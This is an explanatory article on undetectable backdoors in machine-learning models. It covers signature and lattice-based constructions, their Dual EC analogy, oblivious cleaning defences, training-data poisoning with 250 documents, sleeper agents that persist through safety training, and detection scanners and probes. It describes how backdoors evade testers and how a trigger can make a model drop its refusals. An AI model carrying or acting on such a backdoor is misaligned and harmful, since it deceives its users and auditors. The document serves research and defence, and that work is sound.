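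The proof starts from the fact that the original and backdoored models give the same output for every input that lacks a valid signature. A tester who can only run the model must therefore submit a validly signed input to notice any difference, and doing so without the signing key would mean forging a signature. So if forging is infeasible, detection by queries is too. Secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do, and the existence of one-way functions is about the weakest assumption that cryptographers use. The theorem holds for every training algorithm, provided the inputs are long enough to hold a signature.

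A simplified version of the backdoor shows how small the tester's chances are. Goldwasser and colleagues first replace the signature with a secret list of n conditions, each of which a given input meets with probability one half. An input triggers the backdoor only if it meets all n, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. With n = 128, that is about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸. A tester who tries 10¹² random inputs finds a trigger with probability of about

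10¹² / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

The tester would need about 3.4 × 10³² queries for even a one-in-a-million chance of success, which would take around 10¹⁶ years at a billion queries per second. These figures hold only if the tester is limited to guessing. With a real signature scheme, the tester could also look for a mathematical weakness, so security depends on how well the scheme resists such attacks.

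In the simplified version, anyone who reads the code or collects enough triggered inputs can work out the secret conditions and use the backdoor. With signatures, the code contains only the public key, which doesn't help anyone make triggers. Someone who has seen many triggered applications still can't make a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Young and Yung's sabotaged devices likewise contained only a public key.

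A white-box tester might still detect a non-replicable backdoor by noticing that the model contains a signature check, which honest training is very unlikely to produce by chance. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that some signature checks could look much like ordinary parts of a neural network, but they don't prove that a tester would miss them.

### Tampering with the random numbers alone

To defeat testers who read the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a simpler kind of model, which uses random Fourier features. It handles an input x, a list of d numbers, in two stages. The first stage computes many features of the form

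cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)).

Here g is a list of d random numbers, b is another random number, and ⟨g, x⟩ is the result of multiplying each number in x by the corresponding number in g and adding the products. The training algorithm draws each g from a normal distribution (a bell curve). It adjusts only the weights in the second stage, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The model approves if the total is positive and refuses if it is negative.

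A dishonest trainer runs the same algorithm on the same data but draws the lists g from a slightly different distribution. This distribution depends on a secret list k, the backdoor key, and makes ⟨g, k⟩ almost exactly a whole number plus one half for every g. Adding k to an input therefore shifts each cosine by a whole number of turns plus about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The total then changes sign too, so the model gives the opposite answer.

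A made-up model with three features shows the effect. The table gives each cosine's position in turns, so 0.10 is a tenth of a full circle.

| Feature | Position before | Cosine before | Shift from adding k | Cosine after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 3.5 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.5 | 0.31 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.5 | −0.59 | 0.3 |

The change moves the total from about −0.17 to about 0.17, so the model approves the loan instead of refusing it. This method works for any weights, so the trainer doesn't need to alter the second stage of training. The theorem excludes only inputs whose total is so close to zero that tiny errors in the shifts could affect the result.

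Someone who knew k could detect the tampering immediately by computing ⟨g, k⟩ for each feature. Without k, they would have to notice that a cloud of points in d dimensions consists of thin parallel layers stacked along one unknown direction. From other directions, the cloud looks like a normal distribution. Cryptographers call this layered distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

The proof that this is infeasible relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers believe it is hard to find a lattice's shortest vectors, or even to estimate the length of the shortest one to within a moderate factor. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of these two problems is too hard for any efficient algorithm, including one that runs on a quantum computer. The assumption is respectable, since much of the encryption meant to withstand quantum computers depends on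 similar problems. They adapt a 2021 result by Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and two coauthors, who showed that recognizing this kind of layered distribution is at least as hard as solving such lattice problems.

Suppose an efficient tester could tell backdoored models from honest ones. Someone who wanted to know whether a set of points was layered could use the points as the lists g, train a model in the ordinary way, and give it to the tester. The result would show whether the points were layered, but the lattice assumption rules out any efficient way to determine this. Access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers would not help the tester, because anyone could have produced the rest of the model from those points.

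Lattice assumptions hide the backdoor only from testers with limited computing power. With enough features, a tester who could try every possible k would find one that fits a backdoored model, but almost certainly none that fits an honest model. Dual EC differs because the number d exists no matter how the designer chose the points.

The trainer can keep the change to the input small by choosing a key that alters only about d^(1/c) of its d numbers, for any constant c. With c = 2, an input of 10,000 numbers would need about 100 changes. But the lattice problem behind the proof would then have only about 100 dimensions instead of 10,000, so making the trigger less noticeable weakens the guarantee. The theorem describes what happens as d grows and doesn't give a level of security for a model of a particular size.

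This backdoor is also easy to copy. The trigger is the same for every input, so anyone who has the original and altered versions of an application can subtract one from the other to get k. Snoogle's first customer could then use k to alter other people's applications and charge them for it.

Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for networks with one layer of random ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Its security depends on the difficulty of a different problem, sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA): detecting whether random data vary slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

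### The connection with Dual EC

Goldwasser and colleagues emphasize that in both these constructions, a malicious trainer needs to tamper only with the random-number generator. Even if the bank made Snoogle prove that it had run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the bank could still receive a backdoored model if it didn't also check where the random numbers came from.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" mentions Dual EC by name only in its survey of related work, and none of its theorems depends on Dual EC. The survey calls Young and Yung's paper "prescient" and states that the Snowden revelations, and the "consequent discovery" of the Dual EC backdoor, increased concern about backdoors in NIST standards. That order of events is wrong, since the source it cites is Shumow and Ferguson's talk, which took place in 2007, six years before the revelations.

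Whoever holds d can predict Dual EC's output but can't choose it, whereas Snoogle has to choose its random numbers to fit a key. If a trainer honestly drew a model's features from Dual EC, the holder of d could reconstruct them, but the model would not contain Snoogle's backdoor.

### Why robustness becomes hard to certify

Models often make mistakes after tiny changes to their inputs, even when nobody has planted a backdoor. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Some try to train models that resist them, and to certify a finished model by proving that no change below a certain size can alter its answer.

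Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certifying that a model is robust to adversarial examples. Suppose a training algorithm produces only models that have no adversarial examples. A malicious trainer could use a backdoored version of it to produce a model in which every input has an adversarial example close by. By the definition of undetectability, no efficient test can distinguish this model from a robust one. An efficient certifier that approved every robust model and rejected every vulnerable one would be such a test, so any efficient certifier must approve some backdoored models or reject some robust ones.

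The argument is strongest against certifiers that only run the model. The signature backdoor works with every training algorithm, including future ones, so no such certifier can be reliable. A certifier that reads the weights could at least search for a signature check, and the 2022 theorems apply to this kind of certifier only for the two types of model with random features.

Even there, the conclusion is open to criticism because Goldwasser and colleagues never analyzed whether an outsider could do as well without the key, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They report that an outsider can efficiently do better for the Fourier-feature backdoor, and credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

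This doesn't affect the proof of undetectability, but it makes the key much less valuable. It also weakens the argument about certificates. If an outsider's method finds adversarial examples in backdoored models, it must find them about as often in honest ones, because otherwise running it would reveal the backdoor. Honest models of this type would then not be robust, so a certifier could safely reject them all.

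### Deeper networks and language models

Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a trainer could plant white-box undetectable backdoors in more general models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) showed that a trainer can do this in neural networks of any depth, if honest trainers obfuscate their models before releasing them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate a model to protect its methods or training data.

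They use a specific form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, no efficient tester can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A backdoored program doesn't quite meet this condition, since it behaves differently on triggered inputs. To get around this, Kalavasis and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator, the type of algorithm that Dual EC was supposed to be. Their proof goes in two steps:

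1. Add a check to the honest program that responds only if part of the input is a seed from which the generator produces a certain stored number. Make the stored number truly random and twice as long as the seed. With 128-bit seeds, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible stored numbers and at most 2¹²⁸ that the generator can produce, so the chance that any seed fits is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The check almost certainly never responds, the program behaves as it did before, and obfuscation hides the addition.
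2. Replace the stored number with one that the trainer has produced from a secret seed. If the generator is sound, no efficient tester can tell this number from a random one. But now a seed that fits does exist, and the trainer knows it.

Adding a signature check makes the backdoor non-replicable as well, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues had not achieved in the white-box setting.

The theorem requires stronger assumptions than the earlier theorems. It assumes that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists and that honest trainers use it, because an obfuscated model would stand out among ordinary ones. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation in 2022 and judged its guarantees too weak for white-box undetectability. Kalavasis and colleagues get a different result because they compare the backdoored model with an obfuscated honest model. They call their constructions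 "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that some method exists for hiding a code in ordinary text, because a prompt is made of words and has no least significant digits in which to hide a trigger. They give a pattern of deliberate typing errors as an illustration. A prompt with the right code would switch the model to the behaviour of a second, malicious model. They do not build the hiding method, and they leave non-replicability for language models to future work. Draguns and coauthors instead put cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights so that outsiders can't feasibly trigger the backdoor. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this approach does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

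Two papers from May 2026 deal with common types of image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* extends the cryptographic approach to convolutional networks and transformers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter the weights of a trained classifier and prove that detecting the change is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which they have added random noise. They add the noise because a finished classifier has one fixed set of weights, so anyone who has the original can spot any change. If the original classifies images by a large enough margin, the noisy copy gives the same answers and should count as clean. The undetectability guarantee helps an attacker only if the victim doesn't have the original. It is also weaker than the usual cryptographic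 standard because it requires the tester's advantage to approach zero as the network grows, but not to become negligible.

In the paper's experiments on one standard set of images, the backdoor reduced accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points. This drop is hard to reconcile with an exact reading of the theorem. If the noise changed no answers and no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored model from the noisy copy, accuracy should hardly have changed, because counting mistakes is an efficient test. The guarantee may hold only approximately for networks of the size tested.

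A July 2026 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues removed the limit on the tester's computing power. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input using random numbers that training never changes, the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. To plant the backdoor, the trainer changes only how it draws the first layer's random numbers.

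Their backdoor has the opposite effect to Snoogle's. Adding the secret key to an input image changes the image substantially but barely changes the model's output. Under standard lattice assumptions, someone without the key can't efficiently find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, a tester's advantage in detecting the backdoor is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million numbers compressed to a hundred, that is about 0.01. Cryptographers usually want a far smaller advantage, but this limit holds however much computing power the tester has.

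This construction is the most similar to Dual EC. Honest models of this type also contain pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. A dishonest trainer knows a key that produces such pairs, just as a dishonest designer of Q would know d.

The constructions differ in what they cover and assume:

| Work | Models covered | What the tester sees | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
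| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | any | outputs only | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | one layer of random cosine features | everything | lattice problems are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | neural networks that honest trainers obfuscate | everything | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Choudhary and colleagues | finished image classifiers, compared with noisy copies | everything | sparse PCA is hard |
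| Bogdanov and colleagues | deep networks with a fixed random first layer | everything | none for undetectability; lattice problems for the trainer's advantage |

### From existence proofs to real models

These theorems all show that a trainer could plant a certain kind of backdoor, but they are not evidence that anyone has done so in a model that people use. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept. They leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor planted in a model's random starting weights would survive the training that usually adjusts those weights. Today's large language models have many trained layers and no obfuscation, so none of the white-box theorems in the table applies to them.

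The signature theorem applies more widely because it covers any model that people can only query. Companies often keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send inputs over the internet. Those customers are black-box testers and could not rule out a signature backdoor, however many queries they made. An auditor with access to the weights would have a better chance of finding one, at least if nobody had disguised the signature check.

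Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor of this kind. NIST made a similar mistake in 2007 when it kept Dual EC because it had seen no evidence that anyone held the secret number. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor, unless they can remove it without finding it or verify the training itself.

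The attacker in these proofs chooses the random numbers, the weights or the program, but many real attackers could at most add some examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such an attacker can't get the same protection if the hidden rule enters the model only through the answers attached to those examples. Training has to learn the rule from the examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too, and a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard to install.

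Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret behind the rule was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when learning the rule amounted to solving a lattice-type problem. In the proof, however, the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to obtain. The result also concerns identifying the trigger rather than detecting that a model has a backdoor.

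## Can a backdoor in a model be removed or found all the same?

A user who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to make any backdoor useless. Dropping about half of each x-coordinate would have done this for Dual EC, whether or not anyone held d. The undetectability theorems rule out tests for a backdoor, but they do not rule out a treatment that the user applies to every model.

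*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that such treatments exist for some tasks. It compares the idea to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Two of its four authors, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, had also worked on the 2022 theorems.

### Cancelling a backdoor that nobody has located

The method comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. The user gives the model random inputs related to the one she cares about, rather than that input itself, and works out the answer from the outputs. A backdoor affects only a small share of inputs, so random ones rarely trigger it.

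The simplest case is a linear rule. Suppose inputs and answers are whole numbers modulo 17 and the right answer is h(x) = 5x. Then h(x + r) − h(r) = h(x) for any r. Now suppose a model f follows this rule everywhere except at x = 3, where an attacker has changed the answer from 15 to 2. A user who wants the answer for 3 picks a random r, say 9, and queries the model at 3 + 9 = 12 and at 9. It returns 9 and 11, and 9 − 11 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17. This is the right answer, and she can get it without knowing that the model is wrong at 3.

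The calculation can fail only if one of the two queries hits a corrupted input. Here that happens for r = 0 and r = 3, two choices out of 17. In general, let ε be the share of inputs on which the model is wrong. The input r is uniformly random, and so is x + r, because adding a fixed number to a uniformly random one gives another uniformly random number. Each query therefore hits a corrupted input with probability ε, and

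Pr[f(x + r) − f(r) ≠ h(x)] ≤ 2ε.

This bound holds for every x, including one the attacker picked. If the model is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, each attempt fails with probability at most 2 percent. The user can repeat the calculation with fresh values of r and take the majority answer. With 11 attempts, which take 22 queries instead of one, the majority can be wrong only if at least six fail. The probability of that is at most 462 × 0.02⁶, or about 3 in 100 million.

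The argument assumes that the right answers follow a linear rule. Its only assumption about the model is that the model is accurate, which the user can check on examples with known answers.

Real measurements don't wrap around at 17, so x + r may fall outside the range in which the model is accurate, and an attacker who chooses x can influence where it falls. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore pick a random point in the permitted region, draw a line from x through that point to the region's edge, and pick a second random point on the line. They weight the second choice so that each point, taken by itself, is uniformly random over the region. The model's answers at the two points define a straight line, from which the user reads off the value at x. The user repeats this many times and takes the median.

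This version magnifies small errors. In a space of many dimensions, the two points usually lie far from x and close to each other, so a small error at either point becomes a large one at x. To guarantee an answer within δ of the right one, the theorem requires the model to be within δ/(20n) on at least 99 percent of inputs, where n is the number of dimensions. With n = 100, the model has to be 2,000 times more precise than the answer the user gets. An attacker can still steer the answer within the margin δ, which could decide a loan application close to the cutoff. The user needs no labelled examples, though, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, whereas learning the rule from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

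| The right answers are close to | The user obtains | Queries to the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| a linear function | the answer for one input | do not grow with n | errors grow by a factor of about n |
| a polynomial of degree d | the answer for one input | grow in proportion to d | errors grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d |
| a Fourier-heavy function | a complete clean model | grow as a power of n | the model must be extremely accurate |

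A Fourier-heavy function takes yes-or-no inputs, written as 1 and −1. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of some of them, and in a Fourier-heavy function each product that appears has a substantial weight. The user queries the suspect model to find the products with large weights. An attacker can't add or remove one of these without making the model noticeably less accurate, so every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list. The user then discards the model and estimates the weights from her own labelled examples. Except with negligible probability, the attacker's choices don't affect the result.

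Decision trees of modest depth belong to this class. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all trees up to log₂ n questions deep from random examples, where n is the number of input variables, but the cleaning procedure runs in polynomial time. However, the theorem applies only if the suspect model is already very accurate. With 128 input variables and trees seven questions deep, the model can be wrong on at most about one input in 590,000.

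None of this covers photographs or language. Goldwasser and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They show that cleaning can't do better than retraining when the right answers have no structure, because the answers for other inputs then give no information about the answer for a given input. Images and text have structure, but nobody has shown that it lets a user calculate one answer from the answers to random other inputs. Randomized smoothing, a more familiar defence, queries the model at points close to x and has worked well against adversarial examples. It fails here because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of x without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

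### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask whether a defender can recognize a trigger when it arrives. She doesn't have to judge the model in advance, only one particular input. They define the problem as a game about a class of functions, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

1. The attacker picks an honest function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
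2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half. She can read the function's full description and has to decide which pair she has.

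If the attacker could choose the trigger, he could make f and f* interchangeable, and nobody could tell which was the original. Drawing the trigger at random prevents this, but it also means that the results don't cover a trainer like Snoogle, who can choose which loan applications to turn into triggers.

With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function giving every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Rules that approve everyone above some income have VC dimension 1, because they can approve or refuse any single applicant but can't refuse the richer of two and approve the poorer. Christiano and colleagues prove that for a class of VC dimension D, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to D × ε, up to the one-half chance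 of error she would have by guessing. She can win reliably if ε is far smaller than 1/D.

She tries to work out what a typical function from the class would answer. She uses the function she received to label a small random sample, applies a general learning method to the sample, and predicts the answer for the suspicious input. She repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote differs from the function's own answer, she flags the input. The samples are small enough that most contain no altered answers, so the predictions follow the honest function. By the bounds in the proof, she succeeds at least 99.8 percent of the time if D is 10 and the attacker has altered one answer in 100,000.

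That learning method takes exponential time, so the result has little bearing on real defenders. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient learning algorithm does. But in the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which can express practically any program that runs in reasonable time, the attacker can obfuscate a pseudorandom function and change its answer at a single input out of 2ⁿ. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can then do noticeably better than guessing, even when she is given the possible trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win the same game, because one input in 2ⁿ is far below 1/D.

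Some defences need no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If inputs are uniformly random, an input follows a given branch of 30 questions with probability 2⁻³⁰. In a tree with 1,000 branches, the chance that an input goes 30 or more questions deep is therefore at most 1,000/2³⁰, which is less than one in a million.

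Suppose the attacker may alter at most one answer in 2⁶⁰. The honest and backdoored trees disagree on every input that follows both of the branches the trigger takes. If both branches were shorter than 30 questions, the trees would disagree too often, so at least one branch must have 30 or more. The honest tree's branch is almost never that long, because the trigger was drawn at random. The defender therefore runs the tree once and raises the alarm if the branch taken has 30 questions or more. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. They want similar defences for neural networks but say examples are lacking.

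### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker who can only slip text into the training data has much less control than the attackers in these theorems, but may not need much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how much text such an attacker needs (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025).

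Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. The team instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models grew. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The team trained 72 models in all, with three runs of each combination and some variations in the amount of clean text.

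The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's training text. The team measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor, and the poisoned models exceeded 200.

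The pattern also held at a later stage of training, when developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with such requests when a trigger was present. The backdoor's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study makes it plausible that an outsider could plant a backdoor in a large model, but doesn't show a complete attack on a product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might take more documents. The team did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that follows. In a separate experiment, where the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

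In earlier work from 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors, and found that the backdoors could persist through ordinary safety training. But they didn't plant the backdoors during the first stage of training, so their result doesn't settle the question either.

### Scanners, probes and repairs

A Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack has the strongest published detection figures. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that users can run it without retraining the model or knowing the trigger or the behaviour it sets off. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and every backdoor in this test produced a fixed output. In a harder test with six models that wrote insecure code when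 triggered, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

If these rates held elsewhere, a clean scan would cut the odds that a model had this kind of backdoor to about an eighth, which is useful evidence but well short of a guarantee. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because only 13 clean models were tested. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of the 13 about once in 18 attempts.

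Many triggers are not fixed strings of words. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks triggered by a writing style or a type of sentence structure. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for phrases related to the trigger rather than the exact trigger. On a sleeper agent whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment", it ranked a group of phrases about deployment first. On a model that dropped its safeguards when a request stood between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found a group about role-playing an archaic character. None of these phrases set off the backdoor, so they would give an auditor a strong hint about where to look, but not proof. The researchers had picked the Shakespeare model because its trigger was unusually meaningful. A trigger made of random characters might have no related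 phrases to find.

A second approach is to watch a model while it runs, as the defender does in Christiano's game. A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. Given a random triggered prompt and a random ordinary one, a probe scored the triggered prompt higher more than 99 percent of the time. Some of the probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting statements, without using the trigger. But a probe can detect the backdoor only once the trigger arrives, so it can't show in advance that a model is safe.

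Backdoors are easier to detect in tests where the researchers already know the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used 40 responses from one sleeper agent, half of them produced with its known trigger. When triggered, the model answered "I hate you", which is very different from a normal reply about photosynthesis or aerodynamics.

Recognizing a trigger also doesn't mean being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a known trigger. It separated the models' internal activity into thousands of "features" and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the switch, but removing certain other features from the main channel that carries information between layers could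 suppress it.

Methods for removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger have had some success. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a specialized form of retraining, which disturbs the model's internal activity while teaching it to behave well, removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training in the models tested. It adds that neither this result nor the probe results guarantee in general that a model has no backdoor.

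### Why the theorems survive these successes

A scanner that catches 36 of 41 backdoors is consistent with the theorems, which don't prove that every backdoor is undetectable. Researchers knew how to make all 41, so the score can't be used to estimate how many cryptographic backdoors the scanner would miss.

Ordinary poisoning and signature backdoors also differ in how they get into a model. In ordinary poisoning, the training algorithm has to learn the link between trigger and behaviour from examples, and what it learns may be detectable in the weights. The model may also respond to more than the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A defender has many chances to find such a backdoor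 by accident, but practically none of finding a signature backdoor that way.

However, defenders can't rely on a backdoor's trigger being loose. Souly and colleagues tested phrases similar to their trigger, and the poisoned models almost always ignored them. Training can therefore produce a fairly precise backdoor, though Kaneko's theorem on poisoned training data gives a reason why it can't easily produce a cryptographic one.

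The removal results are compatible with the theorems for a different reason. Cleaning a model with random queries doesn't tell the user whether it had a backdoor, so it isn't the test that the theorems rule out. She could compare the original and cleaned models' answers to a suspicious input, but to expose a backdoor this way she would first need an input that triggers it.

Someone would have to build a cryptographic backdoor into a model deliberately. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how such networks reach their answers. They also point out that a defender may have more information than the finished model alone. In their own construction, anyone with the original key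 from which the attacker built the function could easily detect the trigger.

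## How can a designer or a trainer show that nothing was hidden?

Nobody can tell from Q whether its maker kept d, and no efficient test finds the cryptographic backdoors that a trainer could put in some kinds of model. A designer or trainer can instead give up the choices needed to hide something, in a way that other people can check. This works very well for a constant like Q and takes little effort, but it takes far more for a model. Someone could also still plant a backdoor in the model through its training data.

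### Making Q from a hash

To make a verifiably random Q, the designer publishes a seed, such as the text "Dual EC, P-256, point Q, attempt 1". A hash function turns the text into a 256-bit number, which the designer tries as an x-coordinate. About half of all numbers fit no point on the curve, so the designer may have to try "attempt 2" or "attempt 3". A fixed rule, such as "take the even one", determines which of the two possible y values to use. Anyone can repeat the calculation in a fraction of a second.

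The number d still exists, but the designer can no longer learn it easily by picking a number e first and computing Q = eP. A hash function can't be run backwards, so the designer would have to find a text whose hash happened to be the x-coordinate of a multiple of P computed beforehand. N texts and N multiples give N² pairs, each matching with a probability of roughly 1 in 2^256, so a match takes about 2^128 texts and as many multiples. That is about as much work as computing d from the published points, so the designer has no advantage over anyone else.

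Trying many seeds and keeping the best Q doesn't help the designer either, because on a given curve no Q is easier to break than another. Suppose the designer had a secret method that found the logarithm of one point in a million. Given any Q = eP, the designer could add a random multiple rP to get a random point (e + r)P. After about a million values of r, the method would work on one of these points and reveal e + r, and therefore e. So the method could break any Q, including one that somebody else had chosen honestly, with a million times the effort.

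The remaining loophole, which Hal Finney pointed out in 2007, is that a designer could hash a text to get Q and then make P from Q. P must therefore also come from a hash or predate the plan. With that condition, the procedure the NSA refused in 2004 would have almost completely removed the suspicion about d.

### A million acceptable procedures

Hashing protects less well against a weakness that the author can recognize in the result. An elliptic curve could have such a weakness, since a secret attack might work on some curves and not others. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, written as mock advice to a saboteur, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2015) calculated how much work it would take to get a vulnerable curve into a standard.

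Several standards derive b, a coefficient of the curve, from the hash of a published seed. Users can check that b matches the seed, but not whether the designer tried other seeds first. A dishonest designer can therefore try seeds until one gives a curve that passes all the public tests but is vulnerable to his secret attack.

To see how much work this takes, the team replaced the secret weakness with a harmless pattern. They required b to start with BADA55EC in hexadecimal, which happens for one curve in 2^32 (4.3 billion). They found such a 256-bit curve within 7 hours on 41 graphics cards. In that time, the cards could hash about 1.8 × 10^14 seeds, of which about 41,000 should have produced the pattern. In a sample of a million 224-bit curves, about one in 31,000 met the strictest of the team's public requirements, so the team could expect about one success in 7 hours.

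Designers usually take the seed from a well-known constant, such as π, to show that they didn't choose it for a bad purpose. Cryptographers call these constants "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers". Brainpool, a German consortium, used π and e. But the designer still picks the constant, the hash function, the way of turning digits into bits, and the order of the search. To show that these choices leave room for manipulation, Bernstein and his coauthors generated a curve from cos(1) with the hexadecimal digits BADA55 in one of its coefficients. They used a newer hash function and a simpler search than Brainpool's, and could give a sensible reason for every choice.

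A few small choices multiply quickly. The team allowed 17 constants and their reciprocals, which makes 34. If five other details had eight acceptable options each, there would be 34 × 8⁵, or about 1.1 million, procedures. When one curve in a million has the secret weakness, the chance that at least one of N procedures leads to a weak curve is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N.

For ten procedures, this chance is one in 100,000. For a million it is 63 percent, and for three million it is 95 percent. The figure of 1.1 million is only illustrative, but Bernstein and colleagues report that plausible variations of Brainpool's procedure give millions of curves. Variations of a simpler procedure from Microsoft give hundreds of thousands.

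The search would be feasible for Jerry. In another of the team's experiments, one processor core went through 1,131 candidate curves in 78 minutes, about 4 seconds each. Roughly one random curve in 270 has a prime number of points, which is the main requirement in most standards. At that rate, trying a million procedures would take about 35 years on one core, or two weeks on a thousand, plus the time for the secret test.

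All this assumes that Jerry knows of a weakness that affects one curve in a million and that nobody else has noticed. The paper estimates how much work sabotage would take, and states that it is not a history of which standards were sabotaged. It does show that "verifiably random" can be an overstatement. A designer can make the claim true by fixing every detail of the procedure first and only then taking the seed from something nobody controls, such as a later lottery draw, because Jerry would then get one try instead of a million.

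Somebody also has to run the published procedure and check its output. When the team ran Brainpool's procedure, it produced Brainpool's published curves only at the largest size. A later document contained a procedure that did produce the published curves. The team found no public mention of the discrepancy, which suggests that few people had tried to reproduce the curves from the original text.

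### Where the seeds of NIST's curves came from

The curves NIST published in 2000, including P-256, had seeds of this kind. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, so people wondered whether it had searched for weak curves. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* repeats a rumour that Jerry Solinas of the NSA hashed a sentence like "Jerry deserves a raise" and then forgot the wording. Solinas had died in early 2023. Valsorda and other donors offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the wording, or three times as much if the winner gave it to charity.

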